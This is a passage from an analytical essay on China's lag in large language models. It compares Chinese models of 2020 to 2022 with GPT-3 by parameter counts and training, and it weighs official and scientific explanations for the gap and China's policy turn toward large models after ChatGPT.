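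A broader survey from that time would not have warned readers either. *人工智能发展报告 2020*, produced by Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and a joint centre of the university and the Academy of Engineering, lists the ten hottest research topics of 2011 to 2020. They include deep neural networks, image classification and machine translation, but not pretrained language models. Ten-year totals favour topics that were already popular in the middle of the decade, and GPT-3 had been public for only a few months. The survey also placed knowledge engineering, which the plan had stressed heavily, among the fields where China still had to catch up.

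The ministry could adjust quickly to other events. Covid-19 broke out a few months before OpenAI published GPT-3. By July 2021 the major project had one task on tracing infections, another on early warning of epidemics and a third on delivering emergency supplies. It also had two tasks on software for designing chips, after the United States restricted Chinese access to chip technology. All five tasks met urgent needs of hospitals, local governments or manufacturers. In 2021 few such organizations were asking for large language models, so the ministry, which chose its tasks by demand, had little reason to add a task on them.

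## Chinese large models built before ChatGPT

Chinese laboratories had been building large models for almost two years when the science ministry first set a task on them in August 2022. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) examines 26 models released between 2020 and 2022. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the earliest of these, a Chinese language model with 2.6 billion parameters, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3. They trained it on 64 graphics chips for two weeks.

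The table lists the best-known projects that followed. A dense model uses all of its parameters on every token, while a sparse one uses only a small part of them.

| Model | Builders | Money or chips from | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M6 | Alibaba, Tsinghua | Alibaba | March 2021 | 10 billion dense; 100 billion sparse | Not stated (corpus of 112 billion) | 128 Nvidia A100s for the sparse version |
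| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Peking University | Huawei and a regional state laboratory | April 2021 | 207 billion dense | About 40 billion | 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910s |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of AI, Tsinghua and others | Science ministry and city of Beijing | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion sparse | No paper | No paper |
| ERNIE 3.0 | Baidu | Baidu | July 2021 | 10 billion dense | 375 billion | 384 Nvidia V100s |
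| GLM-130B | Tsinghua, Zhipu | Zhipu; natural science foundation | August 2022 | 130 billion dense | 400 billion | 768 Nvidia A100s |

### Who paid

M6 and ERNIE 3.0 stood furthest outside the plan, since two internet companies built them largely for their own purposes. Wu Dao was much closer to the state. Ding and Xiao list the science ministry and Beijing's city government and party committee as sponsors of the Beijing academy, the non-profit institute that built it. They group the academy with Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, which also pool money, staff and chips from government, universities and companies. They think this pooling suits large models better than the state's usual research grants.

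All three laboratories opened within 16 months of the plan's release. Because the plan required every province to carry it out, its defenders could reasonably count the laboratories among its results. However, Ding and Xiao connect Peng Cheng with a regional development plan and a series of talks by Xi Jinping.

The ministry that left large models out of its July 2021 call was thus sponsoring the institute that had announced Wu Dao 2.0 a month earlier. One of the ministry's advisers, Wang Haifeng of Baidu, a member of Pan's committee, is the last-named author of the ERNIE 3.0 paper, which came out that July. This is further evidence that the ministry didn't leave large models out through ignorance. But a sponsor doesn't necessarily choose an institute's projects, so Wu Dao is only weak evidence that officials had come to favour large models.

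The Tsinghua team behind GLM-130B had more trouble finding a backer. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the team conceived the project in December 2021, no organisation was willing to sponsor something so big and let them give it away. They spent months testing their code on other people's machines, including some with Huawei and Sunway chips. In April 2022 Zhipu, a start-up, offered them 60 days' use of 96 servers, each with eight A100 chips. By the estimate given earlier, renting that much compute would have cost 10 million to 20 million yuan, less than the average task in that year's ministry call. The team also had grants from the natural science foundation, one of the existing programmes that the plan drew on. The team released the model eight days before the ministry first asked for one of that size.

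### Why 1.75 trillion is not ten times 175 billion

Wu Dao 1.0 came out in March 2021 as a set of models. The largest that Ding and Xiao list has 11.3 billion parameters and took two and a half days to train on 64 chips. Three months later the Beijing academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) reported that the new model had broken the record of 1.6 trillion parameters set by Google's Switch Transformer. Foreign reports such as Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* noted that it was ten times as large as GPT-3.

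The 1.75-trillion-parameter model can fairly be compared with Google's model, because both are sparse, but not with GPT-3. As Zeng, Liu and colleagues explain, it was a mixture of 480 experts, whereas GPT-3 is dense. The experts are small networks and, as in Google's language models of early 2017, only a few of them run for each token, but all of them count towards the total number of parameters.

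Alibaba built both a dense and a sparse version of M6, which allows a more exact comparison. *M6* (Lin, Men and colleagues, 2021) describes adding 1,024 experts to a model with 24 layers and 327 million parameters, which brought the total to 100 billion. Each token still passed through something like the small model, so it probably used less than half a per cent of the parameters. The dense version used all of its 10 billion parameters on every token.

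The sparse model reached a perplexity of 9.9 and the dense one 9.5 (lower is better), but the dense model took twice as long to train. It also had the advantage of earlier training on plain text. Sparse training was therefore efficient, but by this rough test 100 billion sparse parameters performed about as well as 10 billion dense ones.

If nearly all of Wu Dao 2.0's parameters were in its experts and each token passed through one or two of them, the model used only about 4 billion to 7 billion parameters per token, plus any that all tokens shared. GPT-3 uses 175 billion for each token. If the ratio between sparse and dense parameters was the same as for M6, Wu Dao 2.0's 1.75 trillion sparse parameters would be roughly equivalent to GPT-3's dense ones, provided the academy had also trained them on enough text. Outsiders cannot check this because the academy published no paper that clearly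 describes the model. Ding and Xiao add that Wu Dao 2.0 was a series of separate models for language, for images with text and for generating images, and that the series included M6. The academy said the series had set records on nine international benchmarks, but those results came from several different models.

The engineering was still an achievement. Google's software for training such models depended on Google's own chips, so the Wu Dao team had to write a version for ordinary graphics chips. In a July 2021 interview, Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0*, project leader Tang Jie of Tsinghua called enlarging models "one of the simplest and most effective ways" to make them more powerful. But he warned that adding experts to increase a model's parameter count would not necessarily improve its performance. By October 2021 such counts meant very little, because Alibaba had trained a sparse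 model with 10 trillion parameters on 512 chips in ten days.

### Too little training for their size

PanGu-α is dense and larger than GPT-3, so its parameter count is a fairer guide to Huawei's ambition. But the model was trained too little. According to Ding and Xiao, Huawei's team stopped after 40 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
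| PanGu-α | 207 billion | 40 billion | 0.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 10 billion | 375 billion | 37.5 |

The figure of 40 billion tokens is in some doubt because the training schedule in *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) implies about 400 billion. The lower figure is more credible because it fits an estimate in *Yuan 1.0* (2021), by a rival team at the server maker Inspur. That paper puts PanGu-α's compute at 796 petaflop/s-days and GPT-3's at 3,640, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day. Huawei's team also wrote that its models were "still under-trained", since their error was still falling when training ended.

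Zeng, Ren and colleagues stopped training because they lacked time on the chips. Partway through, they moved half of the 2,048 processors to other experiments. They had enough text to continue, having cleaned 80 terabytes of raw data down to 1.1 terabytes, or about 260 billion tokens, and used less than a sixth of that. Alibaba cut the training of another large language model, PLUG, from a planned 120 days to 35.

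With the same compute and DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, Huawei could have trained a model with about 20 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The scaling formula used earlier predicts an error of 2.06 for that smaller model, against 2.15 for PanGu-α. This gap is more than twice that between GPT-3 and Chinchilla, although the formula is only a rough guide for models trained on Chinese text. DeepMind didn't publish its ratio until 2022, so Huawei's team can't be blamed for missing it, but PanGu-α had far too little training even by the standard OpenAI had set.

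Parameter counts are thus a poor measure of how close Chinese laboratories had come. Ding and Xiao use them as a rough proxy for performance when they judge the best Chinese models to be not far behind Western ones. Test scores would be better evidence, but Huawei's team published few-example scores for PanGu-α only for the versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. Inspur's researchers compared their 245-billion-parameter model with "PanGu-α" on a Chinese reading test and reported scores of 27.37 for their model and 10.37 for Huawei's. The Huawei score was that of the 13-billion-parameter version, so Inspur's model was nearly 19 times as large.

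GLM-130B is much stronger evidence. Its training took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, almost exactly as many as GPT-3's. It scored 44.8 per cent on the MMLU exam questions, against GPT-3's 43.9, and set a record of 80.2 per cent on a test of guessing the last word of a passage. More than 30 trial runs had failed before the successful one, many because the error shot up partway through training. By July 2022, a little over two years after OpenAI published GPT-3, a university group with borrowed chips could match it.

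Even so, the group's model was too large for the compute available. The group had read DeepMind's paper but chose 130 billion parameters because that was the most a single server could run. For this model, as for GPT-3, DeepMind's ratio would have suggested about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The model's MMLU score was still rising when the 60 days of training ended. Chinchilla, with less than twice the compute, had scored 67.6 per cent that March.

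### Explicit knowledge inside large models

Baidu's model comes closest to combining AI 2.0 with scaling. In *ERNIE 3.0*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) objected that models such as GPT-3 learned only from plain text, which does not represent knowledge explicitly. They therefore added Baidu's knowledge graph, with more than 50 million facts, to the training data.

Their software paired a link from the graph with an encyclopedia sentence that mentioned both entities, then hid part of the pair. In the earlier medical example, the link would be "ciprofloxacin, strengthens the effect of, warfarin", and the sentence might be "Patients on warfarin may bleed more easily if they take ciprofloxacin." The model had to predict a hidden relation from the sentence, or a hidden word in the sentence with help from the link. The facts ended up in the model's parameters, where nobody could look them up or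 delete them, so Baidu gave up one of the main advantages Pan saw in explicit knowledge.

ERNIE 3.0 beat the previous best models on 54 Chinese language tasks. Its English version led SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with 90.6 per cent, compared with 89.8 for people. These scores can't show how much the knowledge graph helped, because it supplied only 0.7 billion of the roughly 540 billion tokens in Baidu's collection, and Baidu had also gathered more Chinese text than any earlier team that it knew of. Baidu got most of its results by training the model further on each task separately, a practice that GPT-3 had begun to make unnecessary.

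In December 2021 Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory released a version of ERNIE 3.0 that was 26 times larger, with 260 billion parameters. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) reports that the larger model scored only 0.4 to 3.2 points higher than the smaller one on eight Chinese tasks when given a few examples of each. On a reading test without examples, the score rose more, from 16.6 to 30.4. GLM-130B, which was half the size of the larger model, later beat it on all 12 Chinese tests that the GLM team tried.

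Tang Jie also came to large models from work on explicit knowledge. He led GLM-130B as well as Wu Dao, and his laboratory at Tsinghua is called the Knowledge Engineering Group. His slides, *大模型时代的认知智能* (Tang, 2023), or "Cognitive intelligence in the era of large models", present this work as part of a five-year plan begun in 2019. The diagram of the plan combines very large-scale pretraining with a memory for knowledge, reasoning and error correction. It also includes GLM-130B and ChatGLM, neither of which existed in 2019, so Tang must have added to it later, and the diagram is poor evidence of how large a model he had in mind at the start.

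In 2019 Tang's group published a program that could answer questions such as who directed the 2003 film with scenes shot at the Quality Cafe in Los Angeles. The program looked up the café, found films shot there and then their directors, and drew each step as a small graph that a reader could check. This is close to what the 2017 plan called for. Two years later Tang was telling interviewers that he aimed to build the largest neural network. A background in knowledge engineering evidently didn't prevent researchers from switching to large models, and Tang's group switched about a year before the ministry did.

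### From a base model to ChatGPT

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. OpenAI needed further steps to turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT. Tang's slides compare the stages of training to a person's upbringing, with pretraining as reading, instruction tuning as schooling, and human feedback as learning to fit into society.

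| Step | OpenAI | Chinese laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Well-trained base model with over 100 billion parameters | May 2020 | July 2022 (GLM-130B) |
| Instruction tuning | About the end of 2021 | A small part of GLM-130B's pretraining, 2022 |
| Human feedback | By November 2022 | 2023 (ChatGLM) |
| Chatbot open to the public | November 2022 | August 2023 (first officially approved group) |

In instruction tuning, engineers train a model on requests paired with good answers. The GLM-130B team did something similar with 5 per cent of its training tokens, which came from 74 existing data sets. These covered standard research tasks, such as finding the names in a sentence or sorting reviews into positive and negative. This training probably helped the model with unfamiliar tests, but people seldom ask a chatbot to do such tasks.

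The papers on M6, PanGu-α, ERNIE 3.0 and GLM-130B report no training on people's preferences among answers. Cost is unlikely to have been the obstacle, since OpenAI had needed only about 40 people to supply such preferences. But a laboratory had to want an assistant that ordinary people would find helpful, and the Chinese teams mostly judged their work by parameter counts and benchmark scores. Alibaba did have shoppers in mind as users, and its researchers had M6 write product descriptions and draw designs for shoes.

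Huawei's team paid more attention to data quality. It removed advertisements, duplicates and documents containing more than three words from a list of 724 "sensitive" words. To choose its cleaning rules, it trained a small model on each version of the data and kept the rules that lowered the model's error on good text. The team judged about 90 per cent of PanGu-α's poems, summaries, dialogues and stories acceptable, but still found irrelevant, repetitive or illogical sentences in its answers to everyday questions, such as how to train a cat. Computer code was another gap. In his slides, Tang credits training on code with improving a model's logic, and dates OpenAI's code model to July 2021 and his own group's to September 2022.

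The Chinese teams did let outsiders use some of their models. Hecate He reported for the news site Synced that the Wu Dao 1.0 team planned online access for companies and individuals. In January 2023 Ding and Xiao found four Chinese models or platforms that the public could apply to use. Applicants for two of them, Inspur's Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B, had to describe their background and intended use. Such access suited programmers and researchers, but it gave a laboratory little chance to learn what millions of ordinary users would ask. The first eight officially approved models reached the Chinese public in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT, according to *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, a commentary from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

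## How Chinese officials and scientists explained the gap after ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 made China's lag in large models a public issue. Over the next two years, Chinese officials, professors and company founders gave many reasons why the chatbot had come from San Francisco rather than China. Some of these reasons would have applied under any plan, while others relate to the directions set out in the 2017 plan.

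### Statements by officials

The science ministry first responded publicly to ChatGPT on 24 February 2023, when Chen Jiachang, the head of its high-tech department, told reporters that the technology had potential in many industries, according to Dawn's *China sees potential in ChatGPT-like technology* (2023). Nine days later the minister, Wang Zhigang, took questions at the National People's Congress, China's parliament. According to a translation in CCTV+'s *China to expand AI application scenarios to serve social, economic development* (2023), he said ChatGPT had attracted attention because it was a large model that effectively combined big data, strong computing power and strong algorithms. He also said China had planned for the field and researched it for many years, but might need some time to reach OpenAI's level.

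Wang compared the technology to engines, which many people can build but not equally well. He also compared it to football, saying in Global Times' *China has done a lot of planning, research in AI chatbots* (2023) that the game is all dribbling and shooting, "but it is not easy to be as good as Messi".

Wang's comparison implies that China was already doing the same work and only had to do it better. That fairly describes Alibaba, Huawei and the Tsinghua group behind GLM-130B, which had all trained large models by mid-2022, but not Wang's ministry, whose major project had no task on large models until August 2022.

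Wang thought producing good answers in real time was especially hard. Any company with millions of users has to solve this problem, but Chinese models had already fallen behind during training.

He also mentioned demonstration projects such as "smart docks", which would let users' needs as well as research drive AI development. Pan Yunhe had held a similar view of demand since 2016. This approach works well for products that customers already want, but hardly anyone was asking for ChatGPT before OpenAI released it.

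At the same event, Wang said that basic research often has no clear path and a high failure rate, and called for a research environment that tolerates failure. Science and Technology Daily's *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023) reports these remarks under a separate heading from his comments on ChatGPT, so he probably didn't mean them as an explanation of the gap. The remarks were still awkward for his ministry, which had set numerical targets for nearly every task in the major project since 2020.

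Vice-minister Wu Zhaohui spoke that June at a conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, the institute behind Wu Dao. *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, a Chinese news report translated by the American think tank CSIS, shows that he credited ChatGPT with speeding up the arrival of general AI. But he named a mixture of brain-computer intelligence, cooperation between people and machines, and the merging of brains with computers as the important future direction. He also described a world made up of people, physical objects, intelligent machines and virtual information. These ideas are close to the plan's hybrid-augmented intelligence and to Pan's idea of cyberspace as a third space. The resemblance is not surprising, since Wu had been president of Zhejiang University, where Pan works.

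Wu said that ChatGPT combined theories from all three major schools of AI, by which he presumably meant explicit rules, neural networks and learning by trial and error. ChatGPT is a neural network that OpenAI refined with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, but explicit rules played little part in it. If all three schools had contributed, there was less reason to ask whether Chinese policy had favoured the wrong one.

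By March 2024 Wu was calling large models the mainstream technical route. In a speech summarised by the China Development Research Foundation (2024), he said AI was moving from a "2.0" stage, typified by deep learning, to a "3.0" stage in which large and small models work together. Pan had used the name AI 2.0 for a programme meant to correct deep learning's faults. Wu may have numbered the stages differently, but his audience would not have learned from him that the 2017 plan grew partly out of doubts about deep learning.

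In a 2024 interview, China Daily asked Liu Dongmei why nobody in China had come up with ChatGPT or Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Liu was Party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development, which studies strategy for the science ministry. She said that large models depend on computing power, algorithms and data, which in turn depend on talent, huge investment and a good environment for innovation. She considered the United States ahead in all of these, but thought Chinese companies were only slightly behind in foundation models. She said China needed better chips, better training for basic researchers, and profitable uses that would pay for further work on models. She didn't discuss whether the state had chosen the right research goals.

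When Premier Li Qiang visited the Beijing academy in March 2024, he saw a blunter assessment on slides with the logo of the start-up Zhipu, the South China Morning Post reported. According to the slides, most Chinese language models were built on Llama, which the American company Meta gives away, and dozens of incompatible Chinese chips made it "very unstable" to train models with 100 billion parameters. These problems help explain why Chinese companies still trailed in 2024, but they explain little about how the gap first opened, since Meta didn't release Llama until February 2023.

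### Diagnoses by scientists and company founders

Several scientists put more weight on people and money. In *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision*, Jiang reported a spring 2023 social media post by Bao Yungang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Bao wrote that a product like ChatGPT needs visionary leaders, first-rate teams and sizeable funding. He thought OpenAI had gained a great deal in 2019 by changing from a non-profit into a company that let investors earn up to 100 times their money.

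Liang Zheng, deputy head of a technology policy centre at Tsinghua University, blamed companies. He told a Chinese newspaper that spring that there was "literally no Chinese company investing heavily in fundamental research". He exaggerated, because Baidu had paid for about 50 years of chip time to measure scaling in 2017. GPT-3 also depended less on fundamental research than Liang's remark suggests. Google had published the transformer three years earlier, and OpenAI's main additions were size, data and engineering. For a project like that, Bao's patient investors probably matter more than curiosity-driven laboratories.

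The most detailed diagnosis is a memo of 12 April 2023 by Zhang Zhihua, a machine-learning specialist at Peking University. He named five ingredients of AI: algorithms, computing power, engineering, data and the market. He wrote that China had a huge market and enough workers to clean and label its data, but could not quickly make up for its lack of chips. He saw the shortage of top people who had mastered both algorithms and engineering as the main obstacle to general AI.

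Zhang thought China was strong in computer vision and deep learning but weaker in language and reinforcement learning. A program that recognises faces works much the same way in any country, so Chinese researchers could keep up with the best foreign work. Deep learning had made its breakthrough in vision, and vision companies had an obvious market. But methods developed for English didn't necessarily suit Chinese, and investors had underrated language technology because the problems were so hard. The Chinese internet was also fragmented, and its text was often poor.

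Reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in board games and similar settings with clear rules. Zhang wrote that Chinese universities could hardly offer an advanced course in it, and he regarded ChatGPT as its great success in language. His view somewhat overstates the role of reinforcement learning, because GPT-3 already had most of its abilities before OpenAI trained it on human feedback.

Zhang then criticised how China trains researchers. Computer science and statistics compete for resources and remain separate, although machine learning needs both. Doctoral students work to meet project targets or publish papers instead of trying to solve important problems. People can teach themselves algorithms, but they have to work on a large system to learn how to engineer one. He therefore wanted the state to build a large shared platform for computing and data, which outsiders could also use.

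Two other Tsinghua scientists stressed scientific understanding. In *Basic Scientific Breakthroughs Are Key to LLM Development, AI Expert Says* (Jin, 2023), Sun Maosong, executive vice-director of the university's AI institute, said that ChatGPT had widened the gap and that six months of effort had narrowed it only somewhat. He thought that whether China caught up would depend on breakthroughs in basic science, because nobody yet knew how ChatGPT worked, and he added that OpenAI's chief executive had admitted to not knowing. If so, OpenAI had built ChatGPT without this understanding, and the lack of it can't explain why China had not built a similar model.

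In a July 2023 speech reported by the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (2023), Zhang Bo, the institute's honorary director, attributed ChatGPT to three technical advances: representing the meanings of words as numbers, the transformer, and learning by predicting the next word. But researchers everywhere had access to all three by June 2018, when OpenAI published the first GPT. His list does not include OpenAI's next step, which was making the model more than a thousand times larger.

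Zhang Bo recognised that ChatGPT could handle many tasks in any field, which no earlier AI had done. But he also described asking an early version for the words of Tsinghua's school song. It made them up, and kept doing so after he typed in the correct ones. He concluded that AI needed knowledge as well as data, algorithms and computing power. In 2020 he had already argued for combining knowledge with neural networks, and Pan and his colleagues reached a similar position on large models in 2024.

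Liu Qingfeng, who founded the speech-recognition company iFlytek and was a member of parliament, spoke during the same session as Wang. SCMP's *China is playing catch-up in a ChatGPT world, Chinese lawmaker says* reports that he thought Chinese developers still had problems to solve in general pretraining and human feedback. He asked for special state projects and a national platform for high-quality data.

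Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, told Global Times' Chinese edition in May 2023 that he would most like to ask OpenAI's founders why they had kept going after the market responded poorly to the first GPT and to GPT-2. He also wondered how OpenAI had turned GPT-3 into its successor with what he understood to be only 100,000 training questions, when other companies had used millions with worse results.

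### The explanations and the dates

China's lag consisted of several delays with different dates, and a cause can explain only the delays that came after it. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and no Chinese group finished training a model that could match it until 26 months later. None of the best-known Chinese models of those years became a public assistant like ChatGPT. The first officially approved chatbots reached the Chinese public nine months after ChatGPT came out.

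| Explanation | OpenAI's lead up to GPT-3, 2018–20 | Weaknesses of Chinese models, 2020–22 | Wait for public chatbots, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong technical direction | Strong | Strong for the ministry, weaker for laboratories | Weak |
| Risk-averse funding | Weak for the first GPT, stronger for GPT-3 | Strong | Weak |
| Shortage of talent | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Poor Chinese data | Weak | Weak | Weak |
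| Censorship | Weak | Possible | Strong |
| American chip controls of October 2022 | None | None | Weak |
| Market incentives | Moderate | Strong | None |

An unsigned Chinese essay on the website Wenxuecity (2023) argued that China's language researchers had followed the wrong American model. They adapted Google's BERT to individual tasks, either to top the rankings and publish papers or to build customer-service programs. According to the essay, almost nobody studied large language models as a possible route to general AI.

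The dates fit, because BERT came out in October 2018 and did better than the first GPT on standard tests of language understanding. But this mistake differed from the plan's, because BERT needs no knowledge graph. Leading Chinese laboratories also changed course fairly soon, well before the ministry did.

The essay also blamed isolation. China's borders were largely closed from early 2020, and OpenAI didn't offer Chinese users access to GPT-3. This may have kept many researchers from noticing how useful GPT-3's successors had become by 2022. But isolation can't explain why they paid less attention to the first GPT and GPT-2, which came out before the pandemic.

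Training a model like the first GPT in 2018 did not require a backer willing to take a large financial risk, though Zhou's question about OpenAI's persistence suggests that Chinese backers would have given up. OpenAI trained the first GPT in a month on eight graphics chips, which would cost about $9,000 to $17,000 (60,000 to 120,000 yuan) at the rental prices assumed earlier. One of the natural science foundation's smaller grants, worth 800,000 yuan, could have paid for that several times over.

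Caution mattered more once models became expensive. In December 2021, the Tsinghua team behind GLM-130B could not find a sponsor for a large model that it planned to give away. Yet money was available in China for AI in general. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, report that Chinese start-ups received 48 per cent of the world's equity funding for AI in 2017, compared with 38 per cent for American ones. China's leaders then thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition. Chinese companies came to dominate the world market for face recognition, so officials had little reason to suspect that they were missing something.

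Some commentators thought technology companies had become timid because of the government's campaign against them, which Singer and Sheehan date from 2020 to late 2022. Regulators stopped the payments company Ant from selling shares to the public and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Both came after GPT-3, and Alibaba still trained its M6 models in 2021. The campaign therefore didn't prevent large training runs, though it may have made companies less willing to offer the public an unpredictable chatbot.

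The best-known Chinese models of 2021 and 2022 were not trained with human feedback, which fits Zhang Zhihua's point about reinforcement learning talent. But Tang Jie's group at Tsinghua applied the method to ChatGLM in 2023, soon after ChatGPT had shown its value, so people either already had the skills or learned them quickly.

His point about engineering is better supported. The GLM-130B team learned from many failed runs, and he thought people could get that kind of experience only by working on large systems. By this account, though, China had few experienced engineers partly because it had attempted few large models. If the government had funded more large training runs from 2018, China would later have had more of these engineers.

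**Data and censorship.** Poor Chinese text was a nuisance, but Huawei's team ran short of computing time for PanGu-α long before it ran short of text. Chinese laboratories could also train on English, as the GLM-130B team did. The Wenxuecity essay criticised Chinese data but acknowledged that ChatGPT used Chinese far better than specialised Chinese models did, even though it had learned mostly from other languages.

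Censorship delayed products more than research. ChatYuan, an early Chinese ChatGPT-style chatbot, lasted six days after its launch on 3 February 2023, according to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023). That April, the internet regulator proposed that companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and model output. No developer could have met this standard, and the regulator softened it in July after companies and scholars objected.

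These rules came too late to affect the models of 2020 to 2022. But China had censored its internet for many years, so a company in 2021 could easily have guessed that a public chatbot would cause trouble with the censors. That risk may have discouraged launches, though it can't explain why PanGu-α had so little training.

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, 29 months after GPT-3 and less than two months before ChatGPT. By then the GLM-130B team had finished training on Nvidia's chips. The controls therefore can't explain anything that happened from 2018 to 2021. Earlier American measures threatened Huawei's chip supply, but Huawei still trained PanGu-α on its own processors.

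The controls greatly worried Chinese developers in late 2022. Singer and Sheehan judge that the controls had a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. A broader shortage of computing power may have held back universities before 2022, since few owned large clusters.

*What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT?* (2022), a post on the personal blog 01.me, pointed out that Chinese cloud companies earned less than Amazon, Microsoft and Google because they sold mainly at home, which left them less profit to spend on long-term research. Zhang Zhihua had counted the market as China's great advantage, but he was thinking of its size rather than the profits companies made in it.

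Low profits alone don't explain much of the gap. Training a model of GPT-3's size would have cost Alibaba or Huawei very little compared with their revenue, and OpenAI didn't pay for GPT-3 out of profits either. But companies had only a weak reason to spend the money until ChatGPT attracted over a million users in its first week. Baidu's shares later rose 13 per cent in Hong Kong on reports that it would launch a chatbot in March.

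The explanations based on direction, funding and incentives therefore fit the dates best, and these factors reinforced one another. In 2021, a Chinese laboratory that wanted to spend 50 million yuan on one general model had no obvious customers for it, and the ministry's calls included no task that suited it. The 2017 plan could have changed those calls.

### Who blamed the plan

Wang, Wu and Liu did not blame the 2017 plan in any of these statements. Wang cited China's planning as a sign of how much the country had already done. In a March 2024 speech, Wu called large models the mainstream route and said the plan had led to a series of fruitful measures. Gong, who had taken part in the 2020 evaluation, wrote later in 2024 about exploring new kinds of chips, algorithms and data, but still described the plan's emphasis on the real economy as a strength.

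Their public silence is weak evidence of what they believed, because the State Council had issued the plan on the central leadership's orders and a minister could hardly have called it a mistake on television. The ministry's actions are better evidence. It had created a separate task for large models three months before ChatGPT, so someone there had evidently decided that the earlier priorities were incomplete.

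The scientists were freer to criticise, but they criticised the wider research system. Bao wrote about leaders and investors, Liang about companies, and Zhang Zhihua about universities. Li Guojie, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which had developed AI 2.0, came closest to criticising the plan's ideas. In *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology* (2025), he called large models a historic breakthrough and cited a 2019 essay by the Canadian researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that building human knowledge into machines helps for a while, but that methods which rely on computing power eventually work better. His argument is a serious objection to AI 2.0, but Li was writing about the whole field and didn't apply it to the plan.

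Criticism of the system and criticism of the plan lead to different remedies. If the State Council had made large language models its first priority in 2017, Chinese universities would still have had few courses in reinforcement learning, and computer scientists and statisticians would still have worked separately. But the Tsinghua team could have applied to the ministry for chips in 2021 and might not have had to wait for Zhipu's offer.

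The two kinds of criticism overlap on the plan's own fund, which worked in the way the scientists complained about. Zhang Zhihua objected to training students by having them meet project targets, and the major project consisted largely of such targets. When Liu Qingfeng asked for special state projects on large models, China had already had a major project on AI for more than four years. His request implies that the existing project was not doing what he wanted.

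Bao answered people who blamed Chinese research institutions by pointing out that Stanford University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had not built ChatGPT either. Most American companies hadn't either. Google had invented the transformer, but it rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, only after ChatGPT's success, and Jiang reports that Bard was received coolly.

This is a good defence of Chinese universities. No university could easily afford a long series of large training runs, and it would be odd to expect Peking University to do what Stanford had not. The same argument is a weaker defence of the plan, because the State Council, unlike Stanford, had set out to guide companies as well as universities. Although only OpenAI built ChatGPT, Google also had strong language models by 2022, including DeepMind's Chinchilla.

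## The turn to large models from 2023 to 2026

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, China's biggest cities had made large models a stated aim, where previously they had been a single task in the science ministry's calls. Companies had been training them since 2020, and governments mostly followed the companies.

| Date | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | | Beijing promises to support models that can match ChatGPT |
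| March 2023 | Baidu opens its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users | |
| April 2023 | | The Politburo calls for attention to general AI |
| May 2023 | | Beijing and Shenzhen publish support measures |
| August 2023 | The first approved chatbots open to the public | National rules on generative AI take effect |
| October 2023 | | Shanghai adopts measures for large models |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 | |
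| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | |
| August 2025 | | The State Council issues its AI Plus policy |
| March 2026 | | Parliament passes the 15th Five-Year Plan |
| October 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro | |
| November 2026 | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max | |

### General AI enters official policy

City officials reacted before the national leadership did. Yang (2023), in *Large models benchmarking ChatGPT to be built*, reported on 14 February that the city of Beijing would help leading companies build models to match ChatGPT. In late April, the Politburo, the Communist Party's group of 24 senior leaders, said that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". According to Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, this was the first statement from a Politburo meeting to promote general AI.

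The quoted sentence doesn't mention large models. The Chinese term for general AI can mean a machine as capable as a person or one with many uses, so supporters of large models and of AI 2.0 could both accept it. Still, the 2017 plan had named general AI only at the end of one list of topics, whereas the country's leaders were now naming it as a goal.

The Beijing Municipal Government (2023) was more specific in the 21 measures it issued on 30 May. Eleven are about building AI, and ten of those could help someone train a large model: three cover computing power, three cover data and four cover large models. The eleventh is about other routes to general AI, including brain-inspired intelligence and embodied intelligence (AI that learns by acting in the physical world, usually in a robot). The remaining ten measures cover uses and regulation.

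One of the data measures resembles crowd intelligence. Beijing planned a platform on which professionals would label data in return for incentives. Pan had wanted such platforms to solve problems that no single machine could handle, but the city wanted this one to supply training data.

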